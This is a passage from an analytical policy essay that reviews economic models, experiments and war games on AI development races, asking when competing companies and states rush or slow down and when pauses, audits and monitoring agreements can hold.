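In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a bigger lead never reduces safety. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that it can, because the competitors in their model can wait. Two states gain technical knowledge in three steps. At any moment, a state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Deployment no longer risks disaster once a state reaches the top level of knowledge. Before then, a state that is behind can still win by deploying something it barely understands.

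Whether a lagging state risks using the technology depends on how hostile the rivals are and how well the state's less advanced version works. A state that is too far behind to have a realistic chance of winning holds off for now, as does one that could accept losing. The dangerous competitor is a hostile state that is behind but still capable. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better, so the overall risk would fall. The leader may also take more risks to win before its rival causes a disaster that would harm them both.

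American chip controls could have this effect if they slowed China without putting it out of the race. This is only a possibility, because the knowledge levels in the model don't correspond to months. Stafford and colleagues consider whether other countries should help a laggard catch up or help the leader get further ahead. Either could make the world safer in some circumstances, but they think reducing enmity may be more effective. In their model, higher enmity never lowers the risk.

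Their other main result is that safety research can make disaster more likely. In one example with fairly low enmity (0.3), the states always deploy their most powerful version if it has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can hold back. Above 20%, both can hold back while one is behind, and if they draw level they deploy only the weaker version. If researchers cut the danger from 21% to 16%, both states stop being cautious, and the chance that the race ends in disaster goes up. Further improvements from 16% do reduce the overall risk, because the states are already deploying their most powerful version.

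A government that joins a project once the danger falls below some threshold could produce the same pattern. If the threshold is too high, a modest improvement in safety would bring in new members and their money while the system is still very dangerous.

These results depend on the assumption that states can learn by waiting at no cost. This assumption fits a defence ministry with a secure budget better than a company that has to pay for its chips and satisfy investors. Stafford and colleagues also focus on the least dangerous outcome that is stable for both sides, so their examples are close to a best case.

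### The price of chips

Governments can change a race without writing safety rules by changing the price of computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and split it between performance and safety. Performance rises with the computing power used for it, raised to the power β. Safety, measured as the odds that a developer avoids a disaster, rises with the computing power devoted to it, raised to the power α, and falls with performance, raised to the power θ, because more capable systems may be harder to make safe.

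If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its safety is multiplied by 2 to the power (α − θβ). Take α = β = 0.5 and a developer with odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, of avoiding disaster. If θ = 2, doubling both kinds of spending lowers that chance to about 74%. If θ = 0.5, the chance rises to about 83%. The threshold is θ = α/β. Jensen and colleagues found the same threshold when they let identical developers choose how to split their spending. More expensive chips make the race safer when θ is above α/β, and cheaper chips make it safer when θ is below.

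Subsidies for a single developer have less predictable effects. A big enough subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wishes, because nobody else can compete and the favoured developer no longer has to hurry. This resembles MacAskill's plan for a joint project that spends several times more than everyone else. But a moderate subsidy can make things worse. When more capable systems are much harder to make safe, it usually does less harm if it goes to the developer that is already more productive, because a bigger gap between the two developers relieves the pressure on the leader.

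Supporting the most careful developer doesn't reliably improve safety. It helps if that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and if only the winner can cause a disaster. If the difference between them is small, the support can make things less safe. If "careful" instead means that the developer expects a disaster to harm it more, a government often does better to subsidise the less careful one, because that developer responds more strongly to competition and neglects safety more when it falls behind.

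Jensen and colleagues base all of these claims on computer solutions for many combinations of parameter values, but don't offer general proofs. The finding about very large subsidies also assumes a fixed prize, so a developer with no serious rivals has no reason to rush. A company that earns more from every improvement, or a government that wants a cure for cancer soon, would still have a reason to rush.

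The model fits companies well because they buy chips. No authority sets prices for both American and Chinese developers, but American export controls act roughly like a price rise for the Chinese side. Jensen and colleagues' calculations suggest that such a rise can improve safety when θ is high enough. The frustrated laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model is a reason to doubt this. The two models differ partly because developers in Jensen and colleagues' model cannot choose to wait.

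### Short races and long ones

In the models so far, every competitor calculates its best move. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, assume instead that developers copy whoever is doing well. They simulate 100 developers that race in pairs. Careful developers pay for precautions and move at normal speed. Careless ones move s times as fast (s now stands for speed) but, with probability p, suffer a setback that loses them everything. Both kinds earn a little from each step, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize.

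The length of the race determines whether careless or careful developers take over. In one example, the prize is worth 10,000 and the market pays 4 at each step. If the race lasts 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step, so finishing first matters far more than regular income. If it lasts a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, and a developer does better to protect its regular income. With a 60% chance of a setback, careless developers take over in the short race and careful ones in the long race.

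The short race is simple enough to solve by hand. Two careful developers share the prize. Two careless ones also share it, s times as fast, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. Everyone is therefore better off being careful when s(1 − p) is less than 1, or

p > 1 − 1/s

For careful conduct to spread, though, it has to do better on average against both kinds of rival. A careful developer gets half the prize against another careful one and nothing against a careless one. A careless developer gets the whole prize in one case and half in the other, so it collects three times as much, s times as fast. Careful conduct spreads only when

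p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are a 33% and a 78% chance of losing everything. Between them, carelessness spreads even though all the developers would be better off if everyone took precautions. It stops spreading only when the chance reaches 78%. With more than two developers in each race, the range is wider.

In long races, the chance of being caught being careless matters more than speed, because a developer who is caught loses that step's income. Han and colleagues also find that in some long races developers are too careful and society would gain if they took more risks, so their model doesn't support regulating every race.

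This model fits companies better than states, because companies are numerous, imitate one another and earn money from each product. Only a few governments could build frontier AI, and they do not copy each other's policies in quite the same way. The distinction between short and long races probably applies to states too. A government has good reason to protect a long-term reputation for careful conduct if it expects decades of gradual progress, but little reason if it expects superintelligence in three years.

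Safety also depends on which developers compete with each other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) ran the same race on networks where a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Carelessness spread much less than when everyone was equally connected. They suggest that regulators could concentrate on an influential minority, which would suit an industry with so few leading companies.

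### How many companies compete

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn 2026), a University of Chicago working paper, models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, each puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

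Each company can also expect to gain from somebody achieving AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, companies keep racing even though achieving AGI would on average leave them worse off. Dziuda's explanation is "Because other firms are racing" (quoted in University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). The previous section's decision rule applies here too, since a catastrophe would hurt companies whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

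More resources for each company always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety changes at the critical number of companies. With few companies, extra computing power can make catastrophe less likely, because the companies spend some of it on safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting the rest. That might be feasible within one country, where a government can block new entrants or approve mergers, but competing countries such as the United States and China can't be merged.

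The study's conclusions about newcomers are more encouraging than those of Armstrong and colleagues. A government-sponsored project that put safety ahead of speed could improve the outcome, partly by making private companies more cautious. The multinational projects described in the previous section might qualify, but only if their members accepted a slower pace.

Competition can even make companies too slow to release a system. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies may delay a release to learn from their rivals' experience. But if being first is valuable enough, they rush, and they rush more when their systems are similar. A middle power that fears accidents more than loss of control could also reasonably wait and let other countries discover which systems fail.

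The Chicago study finds that slowing down can sometimes benefit the company that does it. In its model, a company has less reason to hurry when its rivals hurry less. If one company convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should therefore slow down as well, which can leave all of them better off. This could not happen in the invented race in the first section, where rushing was the better choice whatever the other side did.

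The commitment has to be believable and come before the others choose. A company that could quietly speed up again would give its rivals no reason to slow down. States would find this harder than companies, because no court can hold a government to a promise about a secret military programme. Rivals may also follow only part of the way, as Gan (2026) finds in a different model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Bueno de Mesquita also concludes that companies that ask for regulation may be acting out of self-interest, since a rule that binds everyone would let them spend more on safety without falling behind.

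## Models of when restraint can hold

Most of the models above can't show how rivals come to believe that a company will stay slow, because the competitors choose their precautions only once. In some newer models, competitors can change speed at any time and respond to each other.

### When two developers can pace each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two developers that choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety researchers and institutions can handle. It rises at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while both developers stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable one passes it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both developers' profits.

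Racing means going at full speed whatever happens. Two developers who are level with each other are pacing if they both advance at speed g, which keeps them exactly at the threshold.

A developer's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. Since α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance together. Let r be the rate at which they discount future profits, and suppose the risk of disaster above the threshold is a constant λ. If the two start level at the threshold, each one's future profits, as a multiple of what it earns now, are worth

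1/(r − (α − β) + λ) if both race

1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace

Pacing is worth at least as much when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right side is the growth in profit that both developers give up by pacing. If α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, this cutoff is 0.5. With λ at 0.9, racing is worth 0.345 to each developer and pacing 0.40.

In the invented race in the first section, both countries preferred that both test, but each still gained by rushing. Pacing avoids this problem if it is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its own conduct alone. It is an equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's basic model, because each developer sees the other's capability immediately and can respond to a breakaway by racing too. A developer that breaks away therefore ends up with 0.345 instead of 0.40. As long as capabilities are visible, pacing is an equilibrium exactly when it is at least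 as good as racing for both developers.

Racing can be an equilibrium at the same time. Suppose a developer with a small lead is certain that its rival will race whatever it does. By slowing down, it would then give up profit growth of α, rather than α − β, because the rival doesn't slow down in return. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh with the same cutoffs and overall danger as above, the leader gets 0.340 by slowing until its rival catches up and 0.345 by racing on, so it races. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only when λ is above (1 − g)α.

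| Risk above the threshold | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

In the middle row, both developers would be better off pacing and neither would have a reason to cheat, but they may race anyway because each expects the other to. This is close to the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. An agreement can work fairly easily here, since it only has to change what each developer expects the other to do. In the top row, it would have to make both developers act against their own interests, which would probably require penalties.

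Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Between bitter rivals, β is nearly as large as α, because each side's progress hurts the other almost as much as it helps itself. With α = 2 and β = 1.9, the cutoffs are 0.05 and 1. The two states would gain so little by advancing together that pacing would suit both even when the danger is slight, but racing would remain an equilibrium over almost the whole range.

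Safety research can help or hurt, depending on what it changes. If researchers raise the threshold faster, so that g goes from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the original example fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and pacing is the only equilibrium at a risk of 0.9. If they instead make exceeding the threshold less dangerous, so that λ falls from 0.9 to 0.4, racing is the only equilibrium. The companies would prefer this outcome, since racing is now worth 0.417 to them, but everyone else would face a race that continues until there is a disaster. Stafford and colleagues found a similar problem with modest improvements in safety.

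Two features of the pacing strategy would make it hard to persuade a government to adopt it. A developer that is behind always races, so a leader who wants to pace has to let its rival catch up. Pacing also has to start early. With the original numbers, two level developers that were more than about 0.06 above the threshold would never pause, because waiting for safety to catch up would lose them too much profit and leave them exposed to a disaster in the meantime. Nobody can measure the threshold for real AI, but safety assurance is weak enough that developers may already be above it.

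### Hidden capabilities

AI companies often use a model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by letting a developer hide its progress for a fixed time L. A developer that cheats can then race while its rival is still pacing. The rival starts racing when it finds out, but it never closes the gap that has opened by then.

In the example, cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices immediately, 0.377 if it notices after 0.25 units of time (the units don't correspond to months) and 0.410 if it notices after a whole unit. Pacing is worth 0.40 to each developer, so cheating becomes better when the lag exceeds about 0.61. Past that point, pacing is no longer an equilibrium, even though both developers would still get more from it than from racing. This is the same problem as in the invented race, but here secrecy causes it. Pacing is an equilibrium regardless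 of the lag only when the risk reaches the upper cutoff.

Testing models just before release would therefore be a poor way to verify an agreement, because by then a cheater may have been ahead for months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, track research inside the companies. Their calculation assumes the rival always discovers cheating eventually. Real inspectors could miss a secret project entirely, which would make cheating more attractive.

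Verification also has to let an honest developer prove that it has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each stop permanently. Each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay, during which the company that stopped loses business to a rival that is still adding to the danger. If the average delay is long enough, neither company gains by stopping first, and one equilibrium is for both to continue until disaster. If each learned immediately that the other had stopped, both would stop, provided the danger eventually outgrows the profit from further progress.

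They also consider companies that suspect a rival might be the type that never stops. If trust is low enough, the race always ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster can both be equilibria, and somewhat better monitoring can make stopping harder to sustain. Each company loses less by waiting, so it would rather see proof that the other has stopped before it stops itself. Speeding up monitoring further solves this problem. A partial inspection system may therefore help less than the government funding it expects.

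### What drives the race

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a numerical model of a race between three companies in one country. The race starts when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power between serving customers, making its AI more capable and making it safer. More capable AI speeds up research, so at full speed the first half of the progress takes about 15 months, while the second half, when most of the danger arises, takes only about three.

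Safety researchers learn as time passes, and what they learn makes every later stage less dangerous. A month's delay therefore gives them more time to prepare, but it also leaves the world exposed to existing models for another month. Gan adds up the monthly risks over the whole period to get a total, which is 1.39 for a 75% chance of catastrophe. A company accepts another month of delay only if that removes enough from the total. Counting a point as 0.01, a racing company demands at least 8.25 points, which come from three sources:

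- **Impatience** accounts for 0.25 points. The company would rather have its profits sooner and discounts them by about 3% a year.
- **Harm borne by others** accounts for 0.5 points. A catastrophe would destroy all three companies' prospects, but each counts only its own loss.
- **The contest for the market** accounts for 7.5 points. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5.

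A common rule that set the same research share for all three would leave only the impatience, because none of them could get ahead and the share would be chosen to account for the harm to all three. The table shows the results when Gan removes the other two forces, separately and together.

| | Computing power used to improve capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
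| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the harm its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

If every company also had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the common rule would bring the risk down to 4.1%.

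A research share of 0.06% is not a complete halt, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which gives the companies nearly 3,000 times as much by month 69 as at the start. That assumption is hard to believe, since investors might not keep paying for chips if the companies had almost stopped improving their products.

Racing companies take more risk than they would under the common rule, both because they compete for a prize and because they ignore two-thirds of the harm. Removing the contest first closes 91% of this gap in risk, but removing it once the companies already count all the harm closes only 39%. The contest has a larger effect in the first case because companies that ignore most of the harm take larger risks to win. Averaging the two results, Gan attributes about 65% of the gap to the contest.

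### One company's restraint and a rule for all

Gan also calculates what happens if one of the three companies slows down alone.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one company slows | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

The rivals slow down a little because they have one fewer serious competitor. In each row, one company's restraint achieves 27% to 30% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound every company, slightly less than the company's one-third share of the industry. A cut from 75% to 57% is still considerable, and a company that cared about survival might accept it as the best available. But the company sacrifices more as its rivals pull further ahead, and each company would gain by speeding up again.

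None of these figures is a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made for a worked example. Gan assumed that racing companies put half of their computing power into improving capability, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. This method attributes to the contest everything that impatience and disregard for others couldn't explain. Real companies may also hurry because they enjoy the science or believe they would be more careful with the technology than their rivals.

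If the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. A racing company then accepts a month's delay if it reduces the risk by at least 1.7 percentage points, about seven times the reduction required under the common rule, compared with 33 times in the 75% case. The contest explains 44% of the gap on average, so the harm that falls on others becomes the slightly bigger cause. If the danger is below about 12%, the companies would put more than half of their computing power into research even without a contest. These results also depend on safety researchers learning something useful during a delay. Otherwise, the companies would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

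### Audits and openness

The White House accord calls for internal controls and outside audits but doesn't limit how fast its signatories develop AI. According to Gan, it will not slow the race, because a company that gets ahead still gains as much as before.

Audits could still reduce the danger by making companies work harder on safety, but some of the benefit would be lost. If every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, racing companies would increase their research share from 50% to 75%, taking the extra computing power from their customers. The risk would fall from 75% to 54%. If audits instead made safety research 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% at the old speed, but the companies would respond by speeding up, which would raise it to 66%.

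This argument applies only to audits that cannot stop a company's development. An auditor who could block the next training run until the company fixed a problem would also limit its speed. The AI Futures Project, for instance, thinks that outside risk assessments combined with a government cap on risk would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan also doesn't model how well auditors detect dangerous systems, though detecting them is presumably the main reason to have auditors.

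Gan finds that under full openness, the three companies would choose to slow to the pace of the common rule, even without a speed limit. If every company published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead. Each company's research would also advance all three, so each would face the full danger that its own work created.

Actual open releases fall well short of this. They come months after the research, and companies keep some of the work private, so a head start is still possible. Foreign rivals can read the findings too. Gan also treats the danger as AI that pursues unintended goals and escapes control, which leaves out deliberate misuse. Publishing everything would help anyone who wanted to build a weapon, and a government might reasonably think that risk too great. Letting inspectors see how a company divides its computing power reveals much less.

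### An agreement between two countries

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same model to a leading country and a follower six months behind. About 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from picking up the leader's discoveries. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less to pick up, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

The leader could therefore pause alone for up to a year to do safety research, which would lower the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A joint pause would lower it to 27% if it lasted one year and to 2.3% if it lasted three. These figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when the first one finishes, for example because its AI can protect everybody. If each country's programme instead stays dangerous until it finishes, the chance of catastrophe is 99% if they race and still 79% if they pause together for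 two years.

A country's own safety rules can also backfire. Suppose the leader's government caps monthly risk, and its companies slow down whenever they reach the cap. If we consider only the leader, the cap cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But the companies slow down mainly near the end, when their systems are most capable, so the follower catches up at the most dangerous stage and global risk rises from 80% to 97%. A rule that spreads the delay over the whole period, with 5% of computing power for capability and 25% for safety, lowers global risk to 41%.

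Gan then asks when both countries would agree to pause and pay for monitoring. In the main example, each gets 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other doesn't react in time, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts its programme and both end up with 1. With a probability p of catching the cheat in time, cheating doesn't pay when

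3.2 − 2.2p ≤ 2.5

This holds when p is at least 32%, so inspectors can be far from perfect and still deter a government from cheating. But at 32%, a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

The pause gets harder to maintain even if everyone complies. Both countries keep adding chips, so a follower that cheats can catch up in 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors therefore have less time to find the cheating, which makes monitoring more expensive until it eventually costs more than the agreement is worth.

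| Terms of the agreement | Last month in which both would still agree |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Leader needs a month to restart its programme | 14.8 |
| Inspectors also verify that both do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

The last row is a serious problem because, in the main example, the follower's own research is equivalent to using under 2% of the leader's computing power, which is unlikely to be true of China. A follower with the leader's computing power could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Cheaper monitoring is useful in the main example, but it matters more between near-equals, where halving its cost makes an agreement possible.

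Restraint also depends on how dangerous governments think a race would be. The main example assumes that they see a 40% chance of catastrophe. If they believed the 80% from Gan's own scenario, the leader would rather stay paused than restart after catching a cheat, so its threat to restart would not be credible. No amount of monitoring could then deter cheating until about six months of safety research had made a race less dangerous. In the milder scenario, where full-speed development carries a 25% risk, the threat is credible, but the agreement is barely worthwhile and lasts less than a week.

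Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the figures in months shouldn't guide a treaty. The shrinking time to respond is a more robust result, appearing in every variation that gives a country any time to respond. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium throughout.

### What a government should ask before it joins

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad losing control of superintelligence must be before a state prefers to pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of it and measure the harm against the benefit of winning safely. (Two of the seven, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, work at Tegmark's campaign group, the Future of Life Institute.)

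Their formulas give thresholds for two equal states in a winner-takes-all race where a small advantage matters a lot. Each state will pause if the other does once it thinks losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, but it will pause whatever the other does only once that ratio reaches about 8.9. Between these thresholds, each state's choice depends on whether it trusts the other to pause, as in the middle row of Fudenberg and Koh's table. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, also finds that existential risks that build up during a race could create conditions for cooperation.

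When one state has a lead, the two states' interests differ. A leader with an 88% chance of winning when both behave alike pauses regardless of its rival once losing control is 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The laggard joins it only once losing control is 3.6 times as bad. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard, which has less to lose, keeps racing. Evidence of danger that persuades Washington to pause may therefore not persuade Beijing.

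Most governments that might join a frontier project govern neither country, and they need to know what their contribution would change. A safety case for the project's system covers only part of that. In Gan's example of the monthly cap, the leader's system became safer while the world became more dangerous. A government that demanded evidence only about the project it was joining could therefore get that evidence and still be worse off.

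A government deciding whether to join would do better to ask how the project will affect its rivals' speed. The most useful joining conditions would then be a limit on the project's speed that becomes stricter if rivals accept it too, access to unreleased models for inspectors, and a plan for responding if they find cheating. Under the earlier decision rule, though, a government convinced that everyone else will race may still drop these conditions and join.

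Some middle powers could make a common rule for the United States and China easier to verify, though they can't impose one. Sales records from chip-industry suppliers in the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could help inspectors estimate how many chips each side has. These countries might do more for safety by offering those records to both sides than by insisting on a better safety case from one.

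## Experiments and simulation games

Real people in a race may not calculate as carefully as most of the models assume. They may copy a rival, misjudge the odds or panic.

### A race for small sums of money

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired people online to play rival technology companies. The 340 who finished were 28 years old on average, and 44% were South African. Each earned £2 for taking part and could win up to £5 more.

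In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in that round, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The game lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, which makes nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

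The winner, but not the loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas give these average earnings for a player if both sides stick to one option throughout:

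| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Only this player Unsafe | Only the rival Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

In the group with a maximum risk of 10%, Unsafe gives a player a higher payoff whatever the rival does. In the 60% and 90% groups, a player does best by matching the rival, which makes the race a trust dilemma like the one Katzke and Futerman describe. At 60%, staying Safe is better only if the rival is at least 68% likely to do the same, while at 90% a 3% chance is enough.

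This difference hardly affected the players, who chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups from the second round on. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that the 90% group would be more careful, and it was wrong. One reason to take some risk even at 90% is that a single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and over nine rounds it carries only a 10% chance of a setback. That doesn't explain why players chose Unsafe more than half the time.

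The 10% group chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time, but this is weak evidence that people respond to danger. Fernández Domingos and Han added that group after seeing how the first players behaved. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe choices is no longer statistically significant in a regression that adjusts for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks.

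### Rivalry or a taste for risk?

People might choose Unsafe because they enjoy gambling or because they have a rival. To separate the two, Fernández Domingos and Han first asked each player to pick one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. They then kept the rules of competition the same for everyone and checked whether players who had picked riskier gambles were more reckless in the race. They were not, so a second registered prediction failed. But one choice among six gambles is a crude measure and could have missed a weak link.

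The rival's behaviour was a better predictor. If a player had just chosen Safe, seeing the rival choose Unsafe nearly doubled the odds that the player would switch to Unsafe, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. In Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result just missed statistical significance.

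The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by 34%, for example from a 50% chance to about 57%. This result is only just significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round (p = 0.113). The effect also depends on the player's previous choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. A simpler analysis that averages over all these situations shows no clear effect of being ahead or behind.

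So the experiment gives some support to the frustrated laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model, but not much. It also cannot show that competition makes people less careful, because every player had a competitor. That would take a comparison group who played alone or shared the prize. (Han received funding from Tegmark's Future of Life Institute.)

### Players who copy each other

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of their game, in which simulated players copy more successful ones, as in Han and colleagues' model. Of the four strategies, one always chooses Safe and another always chooses Unsafe. The other two copy the rival's last move, but one starts with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Earlier models of this type mostly left out players who start aggressively and then respond to their rival.

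When the simulated players respond strongly to earnings, the always-Unsafe strategy wins at a maximum risk of 10%. Copiers that start with Unsafe win at 60%, and copiers that start with Safe win at 90%. The always-Safe strategy never wins. All copiers follow the same rule from the second round on, so two that start with the same move, whether Safe or Unsafe, keep repeating it. This is close to Fudenberg and Koh's result that racing and pacing can each sustain themselves, and it suggests that an agreement would help most before anyone has started to cut corners on safety.

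The model fits the real players less well than this suggests. At a maximum risk of 90%, it predicts almost no Unsafe choices, but the players chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han get closer to the data by assuming people barely respond to earnings and often switch strategy at random, but under those assumptions the strategies hardly differ. None of the four strategies takes account of who is ahead, so the model also can't explain the finding about falling behind.

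The setback rule also limits what we can learn about states from the game. A copier that starts with Safe against an Unsafe rival stays half a step behind for the whole game, so it never risks a setback. At 90%, losing this way is sensible. But a country that lost a race to superintelligence would not be protected if the winner lost control, so a real government has less reason to hang back than these players had.

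### Role-playing games

In a role-playing game, players can also negotiate, threaten each other and invent policies. The best-known game about AI races is Intelligence Rising, in which four teams play governments and AI companies for four or five hours. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had cut off all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely.

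The team's decision is evidence of how informed people behave when told to win a race. The moderator introduced the greater chance of an invasion, so that result isn't evidence. Ross Gruetzemacher, who helped design the game, told Axios that its race conditions are very sensitive to who holds power in the United States. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), players sometimes prioritize safety if they treat it as part of national security. This hints at how to persuade a government, but it can't be used to estimate a rate of cooperation, because sessions with a cautious American president and a reckless one are practically different games.

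RAND has run hundreds of simulations about AGI, with policymakers, business leaders and academics among the players, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. The most relevant is Two Moonshots. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of it. Players advise the US president. They first learn that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, then that an American company believes it has already built AGI and wants government support.

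Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American AI or obstructing China's. Those who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. A belief about the danger therefore came before a recommendation to cooperate, as Roussel and colleagues' model would predict. The players' other main consideration was whether the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage. Players who expected a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures, in which someone would presumably ask for a safety case.

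Girven, of RAND, calls the exercises a "growing empirical base" for understanding how people reason about AGI. They are better evidence of how people reason than of what would happen. The players choose among courses of action that their simulated staff present, and in Two Moonshots China's programme is scripted. Nobody on the Chinese side can accept an offer or break a promise, so the game cannot test whether an understanding with China would last.

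A disaster might not push governments towards safety either. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four sessions of a game in which AI agents launch a worldwide cyberattack. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. In the models, everyone recognises an AI disaster when it happens, but a government in this game could mistake one for a rival's attack, which would make the race worse.

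### European officials and a national AI champion

Three exercises in 2026 came closer to the question of joining, because the government in the scenario had already joined frontier AI development. For *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) asked 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France to play their country's cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model whose developer had public money and political support, for large-scale cyberattacks.

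The officials had no way to judge how dangerous the model was except the developer's own assessment. Acting against the company would also have meant admitting that the government had supervised it badly and damaging an asset the government had paid for. Afterwards, the officials listed independent technical capacity to evaluate AI among their priorities, and they saw public funding and purchasing as leverage for getting more information from developers.

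That would be a joining condition. The exercise suggests that a government should set the condition before it pays, because afterwards a minister has a personal reason not to find a problem. None of the models in the previous sections includes this effect. In the decision rule, a state weighs the risk once and then joins or stays out, but these officials found that joining had made it harder to act on what they learned later.

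In the second half of the exercise, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The government's leverage over its own champion was then of little use, which is the weakness of entry rules described in the first section. The officials also wanted international cooperation but found negotiations too slow to help during the crisis.

### What the public would accept

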